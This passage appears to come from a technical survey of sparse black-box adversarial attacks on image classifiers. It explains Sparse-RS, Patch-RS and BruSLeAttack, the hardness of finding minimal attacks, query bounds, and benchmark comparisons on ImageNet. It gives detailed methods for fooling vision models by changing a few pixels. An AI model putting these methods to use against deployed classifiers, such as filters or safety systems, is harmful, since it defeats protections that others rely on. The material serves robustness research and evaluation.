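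The fraction $\alpha$ shrinks over time, so early steps exchange many pixels at once and explore widely, while late steps adjust a nearly finished solution. The schedule divides a single setting, $\alpha_{\text{init}}$, by 2 in the first stage, then by 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and finally 20. Croce and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ to 0.3 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. The pixel counts below follow the rounding in their published code.

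| Step, with a budget of 10,000 queries | $\alpha$ | Pixels exchanged, $k = 50$ | Pixels exchanged, $k = 150$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.15 | 7 | 22 |
| 51–200 | 0.075 | 3 | 11 |
| 201–500 | 0.06 | 3 | 9 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.05 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.0375 | 1 | 5 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 4 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.025 | 1 | 3 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 |
| after 8,000 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |

The paper rounds to the nearest whole number, which at $k = 50$ would keep two-pixel exchanges going until step 4,000. But the code rounds down, so it switches to single pixels after step 1,000.

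The length of each stage is proportional to the query budget, so each stage lasts ten times as long with 100,000 queries as with 10,000. After 10,000 queries, a run with the larger budget is still making large exchanges, while a run with the smaller budget has moved on to single pixels. On a graph of success rate against queries, the larger-budget run's rate at 10,000 queries is therefore not the rate that an attacker limited to 10,000 would get.

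### Two steps by hand

This invented example uses a grey image of 3 by 3 pixels, all at 0.5, with $k = 2$ and one pixel exchanged per step. The original image has a margin of 0.30. The model is linear, so the effects of separate pixels add up. The grid shows how much the margin changes when each pixel turns white. Turning a pixel black has the opposite effect. The attacker cannot see these numbers.

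| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Centre | −0.04 | +0.20 | −0.06 |
| Bottom | +0.08 | −0.01 | −0.15 |

Suppose the random start turns the centre-left and bottom-left pixels white. The search then goes like this:

| Query | Exchange | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random start | 0.30 − 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.34 | Record as the starting loss |
| 2 | Restore bottom left, turn the middle pixel black | 0.30 − 0.04 − 0.20 = 0.06 | Accept, since 0.06 < 0.34 |
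| 3 | Restore centre left, turn top right white | 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.15 | Reject, since 0.15 > 0.06 |

The starting image is worse than the untouched one, but this does no harm because the search compares each proposal only with the best image it has built so far. The rejected step still uses a query. It failed only because of its colour. The same pixel in black would have brought the margin to 0.05, and the search would have kept it. After the rejection, the image again has a white pixel at centre left and a black one in the middle. If a later step swaps the centre-left pixel for a white one at bottom right, the margin drops to −0.05 and the attack stops.

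There are 36 pairs of positions and four ways to colour each pair, which gives 144 candidates, and only one of them causes an error. Random sampling would need 144 queries on average. Random search needs roughly 35, because once one of the two right pixels is in place, each step has a 1 in 28 chance of adding the other.

Exchanging pixels also avoids the problem that a greedy search had with changes A, B and C, where A was the best single change but B and C were the pair that worked. A random search that holds A and C can exchange A for B in one step, and it would accept the exchange because the margin would then fall by 0.20 instead of 0.12. A pair of pixels that helps only when both are present is harder to find, because exchanging one pixel at a time brings no gain until the second is added. This is one reason to exchange several pixels at once early in the search.

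The search can test only a tiny share of the possible exchanges. With $k = 50$ on ImageNet, there are 50 pixels to drop, 50,126 to add and eight colours for each, which makes about 20 million single exchanges. Random search works because so many of these exchanges lower the margin. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* estimates that, shortly before step 1,000, about 5% of random single exchanges would still do so on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, and 0.2% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Both estimates cover images that the attack had not yet fooled, and both use the gradient to choose the new pixel's colour, so Sparse-RS with its random colours would probably find fewer.

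### The full budget and extreme colours

Sparse-RS changes all $k$ pixels from the first query, so it wastes no early queries on images with too few changes to fool the model. However, some of the changed pixels in the final image may not help fool the model, and the attack does not try to undo those changes.

Restricting each pixel to corner values reduces the choice of colour from about 16.8 million, in an ordinary 8-bit image, to eight. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains why this should weaken the attack only slightly. If the margin is linear in a colour value, it is lowest at one end of the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a pixel's red value is 0.3 and the margin falls by 0.2 for every unit of red. Raising the value to 1 lowers the margin by 0.14, more than any other value in the range would, while cutting it to 0 raises the margin by 0.06. The same holds separately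 for green and blue, so the best colour is a corner.

Neural networks are not linear, so an intermediate colour can sometimes be better than a corner value. The same paper tests whether looking for one is worthwhile, in a search that resembles Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to guide its proposals. One version used a quarter of its steps to adjust the colours of pixels already in the support, and another used every step for exchanges. Their results did not differ significantly on five combinations of CIFAR-10 model and pixel budget. This suggests that trying a new position is at least as good a use of a query as adjusting a colour, though it doesn't prove that the best possible image uses only corner values. Similarly, Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful changes in dense attacks were usually at the edge of the permitted range.

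### Results on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues took 500 validation images and attacked two ordinary networks, VGG-16-BN (a VGG-16 with batch normalisation) and ResNet-50. They measured success over the images each network had classified correctly, about 380 for VGG and 390 for ResNet. The pixel budgets were 50 and 150, or 0.1% and 0.3% of the image, and the query budget was 10,000.

Few black-box attacks of this kind existed, and none of them aimed to save queries. Croce and colleagues therefore built two of the baselines themselves, by taking white-box attacks and replacing the true gradient with an estimate. To make the estimate, the attacker adds a small random pattern $s$ to the image, subtracts it from the image, and submits both versions:

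$$g = \frac{L(x + \eta s) - L(x - \eta s)}{2\eta}\, s,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number. PGD0 takes a step along this estimate and then cuts the result back to $k$ pixels. JSMA, an attack based on saliency maps, accumulates estimates at the original image and every ten queries sets the $k$ highest-ranked pixels to extreme colours. ADMM, an existing black-box method, finds a misclassified image first and then tries to reduce the number of changed pixels.

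| Attack | $k$ | VGG: success | VGG: mean / median queries | ResNet: success | ResNet: mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 50 | 8.3% | 9,402 / 10,000 | 8.8% | 9,232 / 10,000 |
| JSMA, estimated gradient | 50 | 33.5% | 7,157 / 10,000 | 29.0% | 7,509 / 10,000 |
| PGD0, estimated gradient | 50 | 49.1% | 5,563 / 10,000 | 38.0% | 6,458 / 10,000 |
| Sparse-RS | 50 | 97.6% | 737 / 88 | 94.6% | 1,176 / 150 |
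| ADMM | 150 | 16.9% | 8,480 / 10,000 | 14.2% | 8,699 / 10,000 |
| JSMA, estimated gradient | 150 | 58.8% | 4,692 / 2,460 | 49.4% | 5,617 / 10,000 |
| PGD0, estimated gradient | 150 | 68.1% | 3,447 / 42 | 59.4% | 4,263 / 240 |
| Sparse-RS | 150 | 100% | 171 / 25 | 100% | 359 / 49 |

The means and medians count each failure as 10,000 queries, which explains much of the gap between the mean and median for Sparse-RS. On VGG at $k = 50$, it failed on 2.4% of the images, and those failures contribute about 240 queries to the mean of 737. Among the successes, a few difficult images also needed far more queries than the rest.

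At $k = 150$, PGD0 needed a median of 42 queries on VGG, surprisingly close to the 25 of Sparse-RS. Its gradient estimate can hardly have guided it. An estimate from a single random pattern is just that pattern multiplied by a number, so the pixels PGD0 selects are close to a random draw. It seems that almost any 150 extreme pixels will succeed on about half of the images within a few dozen tries. The two attacks differ on the remaining images. PGD0 reaches an overall success rate of only 68.1%, while Sparse-RS eventually breaks every image. Croce and colleagues also tried averaging more patterns per estimate, which used more queries for a similar success rate.

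The comparison therefore gives good evidence that Sparse-RS beats white-box methods that use a rough gradient estimate. It can't show how close Sparse-RS comes to the best possible black-box search, because no baseline was designed both for a pixel budget and to save queries.

For CornerSearch, Croce and colleagues raised the query budget to 600,000 and, because of the running time, tested only 100 images. They report robust error at $k = 50$:

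| | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch, 600,000 queries, 100 images | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries, 500 images | 98.2% | 95.8% |

If the 100 images were typical, CornerSearch succeeded on roughly 76% of the correctly classified images for VGG and 64% for ResNet. With so few images, these figures could easily be off by eight or ten percentage points, but the gap between CornerSearch and Sparse-RS is larger than that, even though CornerSearch had sixty times the query budget. Testing at a single $k$ does favour Sparse-RS, though.

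### Chance and replication

A random search might succeed through luck, so Croce and colleagues repeated the untargeted attack with ten random seeds.

| Network | $k$ | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 50 | 97.4% ± 0.42 | 745 ± 43 | 86 ± 5 |
| VGG | 100 | 99.8% ± 0.14 | 335 ± 17 | 43 ± 3 |
| VGG | 150 | 100% ± 0 | 193 ± 16 | 26 ± 2 |
| ResNet | 50 | 94.6% ± 0.70 | 1,187 ± 48 | 166 ± 11 |
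| ResNet | 100 | 99.7% ± 0.15 | 571 ± 26 | 74 ± 5 |
| ResNet | 150 | 100% ± 0 | 365 ± 19 | 49 ± 3 |

The success rates barely vary across runs. The mean of 171 queries for VGG at $k = 150$ came from a slightly lucky run, since the average over ten runs is 193. These spreads measure only the randomness of the attack and leave out the variation from using different images. A 100% success rate on about 380 images is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%.

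*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reruns the attack with the official code on 1,000 other ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50. At $k = 50$, robust accuracy was 5.3%, close to the 4.2% that Croce and colleagues found. The results agree less closely at $k = 100$, where the rerun left 1.7% of the images correctly classified, while the ten-seed average above implies about 0.2%. The images differed and the network's weights may have too, so the near-perfect rates at larger budgets may not carry over exactly to other test sets. With only 20 pixels, robust accuracy in the rerun was 20.0%, so success at 10,000 queries depends heavily on $k$ even for an undefended network.

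### What the schedule contributes

The schedule has one free setting, $\alpha_{\text{init}}$, and the attack is not very sensitive to it. Croce and colleagues tried nine values from 0.01 to 1 on VGG. The success rate stayed near 100%, dropping slightly at the largest values. The attack used the fewest queries with values between 0.1 and 0.4, with small trade-offs between the mean and median query counts.

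They then held $\alpha$ constant for the whole run. Small values reached a high success rate but raised the median number of queries, especially for large $k$, because exchanging one or two pixels out of 150 moves the search only slowly away from a bad starting point. Large values lowered the success rate noticeably. Setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces all $k$ pixels at every step, which makes the method very close to random sampling. The query figures in this test cover only successful attacks, so they make large values look more efficient than they were, because large values failed on more of the hard images.

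The median attack ended early in the schedule. At $k = 150$, it ended within the first 50 steps on either network, while the search was still exchanging 22 pixels at a time. At $k = 50$, it ended in the second stage. Half of the images never reach the later stages, which are there for the harder images.

These tests used one undefended network, and the best setting varies between models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* follows the standard evaluation script for pixel budgets, which sets $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ to 0.3 for ordinary models and 0.8 for models trained to resist attacks. For the latter, the script also replaces the margin loss with cross-entropy.

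Croce and colleagues did not vary the acceptance rule. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* varies it for its own gradient-guided search, where it mattered more than any other part of the design. On the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 at $k = 50$, robust accuracy was 3.3% when the search accepted only improvements and 27.3% when it accepted every proposal. The size of the effect may not transfer to Sparse-RS, but the direction very likely does, since filtering matters even more when proposals are random rather than guided by a gradient.

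### Targeted attacks

To force a particular wrong class, Croce and colleagues kept $k$ at 150, raised the query budget to 100,000 and drew a random target class for each image. They also lowered $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ to 0.1, so the search began by exchanging 7 pixels at a time instead of 22.

| | VGG: success | VGG: mean / median queries | ResNet: success | ResNet: mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
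| JSMA, estimated gradient | 0.0% | 100,000 / 100,000 | 0.0% | 100,000 / 100,000 |
| PGD0, estimated gradient | 0.4% | 99,890 / 100,000 | 1.4% | 99,357 / 100,000 |
| Sparse-RS | 98.2% | 9,895 / 4,914 | 95.6% | 14,470 / 6,960 |

Sparse-RS succeeded nearly as often as in the untargeted test but needed many more queries. The median for VGG rose from 25 to 4,914. After 20,000 queries, Sparse-RS had succeeded on about 90% of the images for VGG and 80% for ResNet, and it used most of the remaining budget on the rest.

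PGD0's collapse on targeted attacks is consistent with its untargeted successes being mostly luck. A few random bright pixels often push an image into some wrong class, but very rarely into one particular class out of 999. A targeted attack has to accumulate many small gains, which PGD0 cannot do with a poor gradient estimate.

A limit on colour values makes the task harder for Sparse-RS as well. With 150 colour values instead of 150 whole pixels, its success rate fell to 90.8% on VGG and 80.0% on ResNet.

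### Patches and frames

The same search can optimise both the position and the contents of a solid block of pixels, or patch. Most steps of this version, Patch-RS, recolour a random square inside the patch. At regular intervals, a step instead moves the whole patch, by up to three quarters of the image's width at first and by progressively less later. With untargeted patches of 20 by 20 pixels and 10,000 queries, Croce and colleagues reached success rates of 87.8% on VGG and 79.5% on ResNet. A patch of that size covers 400 pixels, yet it did worse than 50 scattered ones, so choosing separate positions helped more than having eight times the area. On frames, where the attacker may change only a border two pixels wide, the search succeeded on 90.2% of images for VGG and 94.0% for ResNet, even though the border leaves the main object untouched. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) improved on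 Patch-RS in *STROKE* by replacing the single block with thin rectangles drawn anywhere in the image. In their rerun on ResNet-50, with about 2% of the area and up to 10,000 rounds of queries, the rectangles succeeded on 98.4% of images and Patch-RS on 92.4%. The rectangles' area limit applied to the average over a batch, so they may have covered more than 2% of some images.

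## Theory: how hard the search is and how many queries it should take

An attack with a budget of 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 image has to choose 50 positions out of 50,176 and one of eight corner colours for each. The number of possible images is

$$\binom{50{,}176}{50} \times 8^{50} \approx \left(3.4 \times 10^{170}\right) \times \left(1.4 \times 10^{45}\right) \approx 5 \times 10^{215}.$$

A budget of 10,000 queries covers a tiny fraction of the search space, yet Sparse-RS usually succeeds within it. The difficulty depends on the share of candidates that fool the model, rather than on the size of the space. If one candidate in a million did, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰⁹ successful images, and blind guessing would find one after about a million queries.

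### What is NP-hard

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, which introduced SparseEvo, states that minimising the number of changed pixels "leads to an NP-hard problem". It gives no proof but cites two papers on gradient-based attacks. *GreedyFool* (2020) asserts the hardness in one line. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) cites work on related problems, such as finding a few nonzero coefficients that fit a set of linear measurements. None of these works reduces a known hard problem to attacking a neural network.

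Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) provide such a reduction in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They ask whether changing at most $k$ of a network's inputs, each 0 or 1, can change its output. The network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The known hard problem is Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether you can pick $k$ points from a set of points joined by lines so that every line has at least one end among them.

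Their proof turns any such drawing into a network. A compact version goes like this:

1. Give each point one pixel, black (0) or white (1).
2. For each line, joining points $u$ and $v$, add a unit that computes $\max(0,\, 1 - x_u - x_v)$. This is 1 if both pixels are black and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the network answer "covered" if these units add up to less than ½, and "not covered" otherwise.
4. Start the attack from an all-black image, which the network labels "not covered".

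Suppose four points in a row, a–b–c–d, are joined by three lines. Turning b and c white changes the label, but changing any single pixel does not. The smallest successful attack is always a smallest vertex cover, so a fast method for finding the sparsest attack on every network would also solve Vertex Cover for every graph. No such method exists unless P = NP. Allowing grey pixels doesn't make the problem easier, because in this network white always works at least as well as grey.

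The attacker in this proof knows all the weights, so the hardness comes from computation rather than queries, and it applies to white-box attackers too.

The theorem does not protect any particular image classifier. It rules out a fast method that is right for every network, including networks built from hard instances of Vertex Cover, and Barceló and colleagues describe their analysis as worst-case. A ResNet trained on photographs is a single network, and the proof does not show that it is a hard case. An attacker also rarely needs to change the fewest possible pixels. With a budget of 50 pixels, any successful image within the budget will do. If there are many, finding one can be easy even though proving that 49 pixels would not have been enough is hard. Similarly, finding the smallest vertex cover is hard, but repeatedly taking both ends of any uncovered edge quickly gives a cover at most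 twice that size.

The search is still hard in theory when $k$ is small. Vertex Cover is manageable for small $k$ because the time grows as $2^k$ times the size of the graph. Results by Barceló and colleagues suggest that deep networks allow no comparable shortcut, although the proofs rely on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

The problem is easy for a linear model. Each input has a fixed effect on the score, so the attacker ranks the inputs by effect and changes the top $k$. Modas and colleagues use this by treating the boundary between two classes as flat near the image, solving the linear problem, and repeating if the boundary is curved. The query analysis of Sparse-RS also assumes a linear model, but the attacker cannot see its weights.

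### Expected queries for a linear model

Croce and colleagues consider an image with $d$ inputs, each 0 or 1. Flipping input $j$ changes the margin by a fixed amount $\hat{w}_j$, and the effects of several flips add up. The best attack with $k$ flips therefore chooses the $k$ inputs with the lowest $\hat{w}_j$. An attacker who sees only scores could find them by flipping every input once, which takes roughly $d$ queries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528 if each colour value counts as an input.

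Random search can do better if the attacker settles for a good set instead of the best one. Suppose any $k$ of the $m$ best flips will do, and the search swaps one position per query. If $i$ of its $k$ positions are already among the $m$ best, the next swap raises that number when two things happen:

- It removes one of the $k-i$ positions that are not among the $m$ best. The chance is $(k-i)/k$.
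- It adds one of the $m-i$ good positions still outside the set. The chance is $(m-i)/(d-k)$.

Multiplying the two gives

$$P(i \to i+1) = \frac{(k-i)(m-i)}{k(d-k)}.$$

With $k = 50$, $m = 5{,}050$ and 20 good positions in place, a swap has a 60% chance of removing a bad flip and a 3.3% chance of adding a good one. Both happen in about 2% of swaps, so the next gain takes about 50 queries on average. The number of good positions never falls, because replacing a good flip with a worse one raises the loss, and the search rejects any swap that does so.

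The expected total is the sum of the waiting times, starting with no good positions:

$$\mathbb{E}[t_k] = k(d-k)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)} < k(d-k)\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}.$$

This is Proposition 4.1 of the Sparse-RS paper. To get from the sum to the bound, the proof splits each fraction in two, which turns the sum into

$$\frac{H_k - H_m + H_{m-k}}{m-k}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n,$$

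and then uses the fact that $H_n$ lies between $\ln n$ and $\ln n + 1$. The argument resembles the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few cards of a set take the longest to find. With $k = 50$ and $m = 5{,}050$, the first good position takes about 30 queries and the fiftieth about 1,500. The last ten account for roughly 65% of the total.

The table applies the formula to $d = 150{,}528$. Here $k$ counts colour values, so $k = 150$ corresponds to 50 whole pixels.

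| $k$ | $m$ | Expected queries | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 12.2 million | not defined |
| 50 | 1,050 | 33,500 | 44,500 |
| 50 | 5,050 | 6,800 | 8,900 |
| 150 | 1,150 | 123,000 | 158,100 |
| 150 | 5,150 | 25,100 | 31,600 |

In the first row, the attacker accepts only the 50 best flips, and random search takes about 81 times as many queries as testing every input. Random search takes fewer queries only if the attacker accepts a less than perfect set. With $k = 50$, this happens once $m$ exceeds about 265.

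Croce and colleagues call the number of queries "sublinear" when the gap between $m$ and $k$ is large enough, but how the number grows depends on how $m$ changes with image size. If $m$ stays fixed while images get larger, the expected number of queries grows in proportion to $d$. If $m$ is a fixed share of the inputs, the expected number hardly depends on $d$, because for large $m$ it is close to $k H_k$ divided by that share. With $k = 50$ and 3% of flips good enough, this is about 7,500 queries for an image of any size.

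The proposition gives no minimum number of queries for other methods, and the simple method's $d$ queries are not a proven minimum either. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives a lower bound on queries from the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries (roughly, how unpredictable they are). The paper covers adversarial attacks in general and does not specifically address pixel budgets.

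### The formula against the measurements

On VGG, Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries when it could change 50 pixels and 25 queries when it could change 150. The bound for 50 pixels, at $m = 5{,}150$ colour values, is about 360 times the median of 88.

Choosing a larger $m$ cannot bring the formula's prediction down to the measured medians. Even if every position counted as good, the formula would still give $k H_k$ queries, because it assumes that the search has to replace all $k$ starting positions one by one. If each pixel is treated as a single input, which is the most favourable reading, this comes to 225 queries for 50 pixels and about 840 for 150. The measured medians are well below both, so the typical attack ended before a one-at-a-time search could have replaced all its starting pixels.

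This is partly because the real attack stops as soon as the label changes, whereas the formula counts queries until the whole set is good. The real attack also begins by exchanging several pixels at a time, while the proposition assumes one exchange per query throughout. Under that rule, the attack needed more queries at the median.

Colour has the opposite effect. A binary input has only one alternative value, but a pixel has eight corner colours, so a swap needs both a good position and a good colour. Accounting for this would raise the predicted number of queries and widen the gap.

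The most doubtful assumption is linearity. Croce and colleagues say that their analysis "does not directly transfer to neural networks", but argue that it holds approximately close to the original image, since most modern networks are piecewise linear. But setting fifty pixels to extreme colours is a large step, and on ImageNet models the gradient barely predicts the effect of changing one more pixel. When the effects of pixel changes aren't additive, an accepted swap can remove a pixel that would have been useful later, and the number of good positions can fall.

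The low medians in untargeted attacks suggest that, for the easier half of the images, very many different pixel sets fool an undefended network. The early successes of PGD0's near-random choices suggested the same. The formula would reproduce the much higher targeted medians if about 17% of pixels counted as good for VGG and 12% for ResNet. But this match is not evidence for the theory, because $m$ is a free choice and some value of it will fit any median above the minimum of 840.

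### Search with labels alone

There appears to be no comparable theorem for label-only sparse attacks on neural networks. The argument behind Proposition 4.1 does not apply here because it requires the attacker to see whether each swap lowered the loss.

The closest result is older and comes from spam filtering. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, study a linear classifier with binary inputs, such as the presence or absence of each word. The attacker has a message that the filter blocks and another that it lets through, and wants to get the blocked message past the filter with as few changes as possible. Their algorithm starts from the accepted message and repeats two steps:

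1. Undo any single difference from the blocked message if the filter still accepts the result.
2. Replace any two differences with one new one if the filter still accepts the result.

When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose that getting past the filter takes a total push of 1.0 and the current message has four changes worth 0.3 each. Removing one leaves 0.9, which is too little. If an unused change is worth 0.75, it can replace two of the four, for a total of 1.35, and the attacker can then drop another 0.3 change, leaving two changes. In general, if a solution with fewer than half as many changes exists, its best change must be worth more than the two weakest current ones together, so step 2 is still possible.

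The number of queries is polynomial, but it can still be very large for images. With 50 changed pixels out of 50,176, checking every possible replacement of two changes by one takes about 61 million queries, even with only one colour available per pixel. A refinement in the same paper reduces this to about 1.25 million by testing far fewer pairs of changes.

On spam filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, the refined algorithm did much better than its guarantee. The median result was within 17% of the minimum and the worst was 50% above it. Median query counts ranged from 9,000 to 25,000 with lists of 1,000 words, and from 119,000 to 261,000 with a 23,000-word dictionary. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the label (16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other).

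*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang, 2010) extends the label-only guarantees from linear models to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region. Its most general efficient result measures an attack by the total size of its changes, not by their number.

No such guarantee can hold for every neural network. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that accepts exactly two inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search, because every other query returns the same label. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU networks can reproduce any Boolean formula, so a small network can behave this way. A useful theorem about label-only attacks would have to assume something about trained networks that excludes such cases.

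## Head-to-head tests of later score-based attacks

Sparse-RS draws new positions and colours at random and keeps no record of what it has already tried, so an attack that learns from its earlier queries should beat it. The best evidence for this comes from Vo and colleagues, who compared their BruSLeAttack with Sparse-RS under equal pixel and query budgets. BruSLeAttack outperformed Sparse-RS in every ImageNet comparison in their paper, though usually by only a few percentage points once both attacks had used their full query budget.

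The other candidates differ more from Sparse-RS. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) introduced SA-MOO, which tries to keep both the number and the size of the changes small. *Pixle* (Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) introduced an attack that copies pixels from one part of an image to another. *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025; first presented at NeurIPS in December 2024) introduced RFPAR, short for "remember and forget", which trains a neural network to place the pixels. The STROKE attack of Gupta and colleagues covers parts of the image with thin rectangles.

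These are the main ImageNet tests:

| Attack | Compared with | Models attacked | Images | Limit on changes | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BruSLeAttack, untargeted | Sparse-RS | Two ResNet-50s, ViT-B/16 | 500 | 20 to 100 pixels | 5,000 |
| BruSLeAttack, targeted | Sparse-RS | Two ResNet-50s, ViT-B/16 | 200, with five targets each | 200 to 500 pixels | 10,000 |
| SA-MOO | A modified Sparse-RS and three white-box attacks | MobileNet, ResNet-50, two models trained to resist attacks | 1,000 per model | 150 pixels | 5,000 |
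| Pixle | OnePixel, ScratchThat | ResNet-50, VGG-16 | 1,000 per model | None | 5,000 for Pixle |
| RFPAR | OnePixel, ScratchThat, Pixle | Six networks | 1,000 per model | No common limit | No common limit |
| STROKE | Patch-RS, IMPACT | ResNet-50 | 500 | About 2% of the area | 10,000 |

In every row, the team that proposed the new attack also ran the baselines. Only the BruSLeAttack rows compare a new method with the original Sparse-RS.

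### How BruSLeAttack searches

BruSLeAttack starts by making a random picture $v$ of the same size as the original, with a random corner value at every pixel. The picture stays fixed for the whole attack. The search then only has to choose a mask $u$, which is 1 at $k$ positions and 0 elsewhere, and builds the altered image from it:

$$x' = u \odot v + (1-u) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Wherever the mask is 1, the image takes its colour from the random picture.

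Vo and colleagues call the resulting search space eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS. This is right for the choice of a single new pixel, which has one possible colour instead of eight. For a set of 50 pixels, the number of possible images falls by a factor of $8^{50}$. The drawback is that the only colour available at a position may be a poor one.

The attack tries ten random masks, keeps the best, and then repeats these steps:

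1. Keep most of the positions in the mask, favouring those with a high weight.
2. Fill the free places with positions from outside the mask, favouring those with a high weight and a large colour difference between the original and the random picture.
3. Submit the new image. Accept it if the loss has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous mask.
4. Update the weights.

The weights record what happened to each position earlier in the attack. For the position in row $i$ and column $j$, the update is

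$$\alpha_{ij} = 1 + \left(\frac{a_{ij} + 0.01}{n_{ij} + 0.01} - 1\right) = \frac{a_{ij} + 0.01}{n_{ij} + 0.01}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ counts the rounds in which the position was in the old mask or the proposed one, and $a_{ij}$ counts the rounds in which the proposal dropped it and the loss did not fall. The first 1 is the starting weight, equal for all positions. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives the probabilities $\theta_{ij}$.

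Some invented histories show how the rule behaves:

| History of a position | $a$ | $n$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Added once and rejected | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| In the mask for 20 rounds, one failed removal | 1 | 20 | 0.050 |
| In the mask for 20 rounds, four failed removals | 4 | 20 | 0.200 |

Inside the mask, a pixel gains weight when dropping it does not help, so the search tends to keep it. A pixel that the search never tries to drop slowly loses weight, which makes the search more likely to try dropping it. Outside the mask, the search is about a hundred times less likely to pick a position where an addition failed once than one it has never tried.

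The evidence behind each weight is noisy. If a proposal drops six pixels and adds six, one bad addition can raise the loss, and all six dropped pixels then gain weight.

Vo and colleagues describe the weights as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the usual Bayesian way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The standard Bayesian update adds observed counts to these parameters and never lowers them. Here most weights fall below 1, so the rule is better understood as a heuristic in Bayesian form.

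For the sampling step, let $\lambda$ be the share of the mask to replace. The attack draws $\lceil(1-\lambda)k\rceil$ positions to keep from inside the mask, with probabilities proportional to $\theta_{ij}$. It draws the rest from outside, with probabilities proportional to $\theta_{ij}M_{ij}$, where

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |x_{ijc} - v_{ijc}|$$

is the average difference over the three colour channels. Replacing a black pixel with a white one gives $M = 1$. If the random picture has black at the same place, $M = 0$ and the attack never picks that position, which would change nothing.

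The paper appears to contain two misprints that matter for implementing the method. The displayed equation for $a_{ij}$ counts positions that a failed proposal added, while the text and pseudo-code count those it dropped. The text describes the schedule for $\lambda$ as a decay, but it is printed as $\lambda_0(t^{0.24} + 0.997^t)$, which would soon exceed 1 in untargeted attacks. The first exponent is probably missing a minus sign.

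### BruSLeAttack against Sparse-RS

Vo and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, and ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer. This table gives success rates for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the transformer, with Sparse-RS first in each pair:

| Goal | Pixels | Queries | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 200 | 4,000 | 49.9% / 57.3% | 21.5% / 26.0% |
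| Targeted | 200 | 10,000 | 79.1% / 82.7% | 45.2% / 49.0% |
| Targeted | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% / 88.6% | 43.1% / 56.8% |
| Targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% / 97.7% | 74.3% / 86.8% |
| Untargeted | 20 | 1,000 | 52.4% / 58.8% | 29.0% / 31.2% |
| Untargeted | 20 | 5,000 | 66.4% / 72.4% | 46.4% / 46.7% |
| Untargeted | 100 | 1,000 | 88.6% / 92.2% | 71.2% / 73.0% |
| Untargeted | 100 | 5,000 | 95.4% / 98.6% | 92.2% / 92.6% |

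BruSLeAttack's main advantage over Sparse-RS is that it needs fewer queries. With 500 pixels on ResNet-50, it reached a success rate of 88.6% after 4,000 queries, while Sparse-RS needed 8,000 to reach 89.8%.

However, the comparison at 4,000 queries is probably unfair to Sparse-RS because its schedule, unlike BruSLeAttack's, scales with the query budget. If the 4,000-query figures come from the 10,000-query runs, as seems likely from the layout, they understate how well Sparse-RS could perform with a budget of 4,000.

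The results at the full query budget don't have this problem. For targeted attacks at 10,000 queries, BruSLeAttack's lead on ResNet-50 was between 2.1 and 3.6 percentage points at all four pixel budgets. On the transformer, it grew from 3.8 points at 200 pixels to 5.6 at 300, 9.4 at 400 and 12.5 at 500. For untargeted attacks at 5,000 queries, the lead was instead larger on ResNet-50 (3 to 6 points) than on the transformer (at most 2 points). At 20 and 100 pixels, the transformer lead was about two images out of 500.

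The choice of settings adds some doubt about the comparison. Vo and colleagues chose BruSLeAttack's starting exchange rate separately for each dataset and goal, but they do not report tuning Sparse-RS for their larger pixel budgets. Sparse-RS also did worse in their tests than in the original ones by Croce and colleagues. With 100 pixels, it succeeded on 95.4% of images for ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, whereas Croce and colleagues averaged 99.7% after 10,000. The smaller query budget and the different images may explain part of the gap. Still, a three-point difference between attacks is less convincing when two papers' results for the same attack differ by four points.

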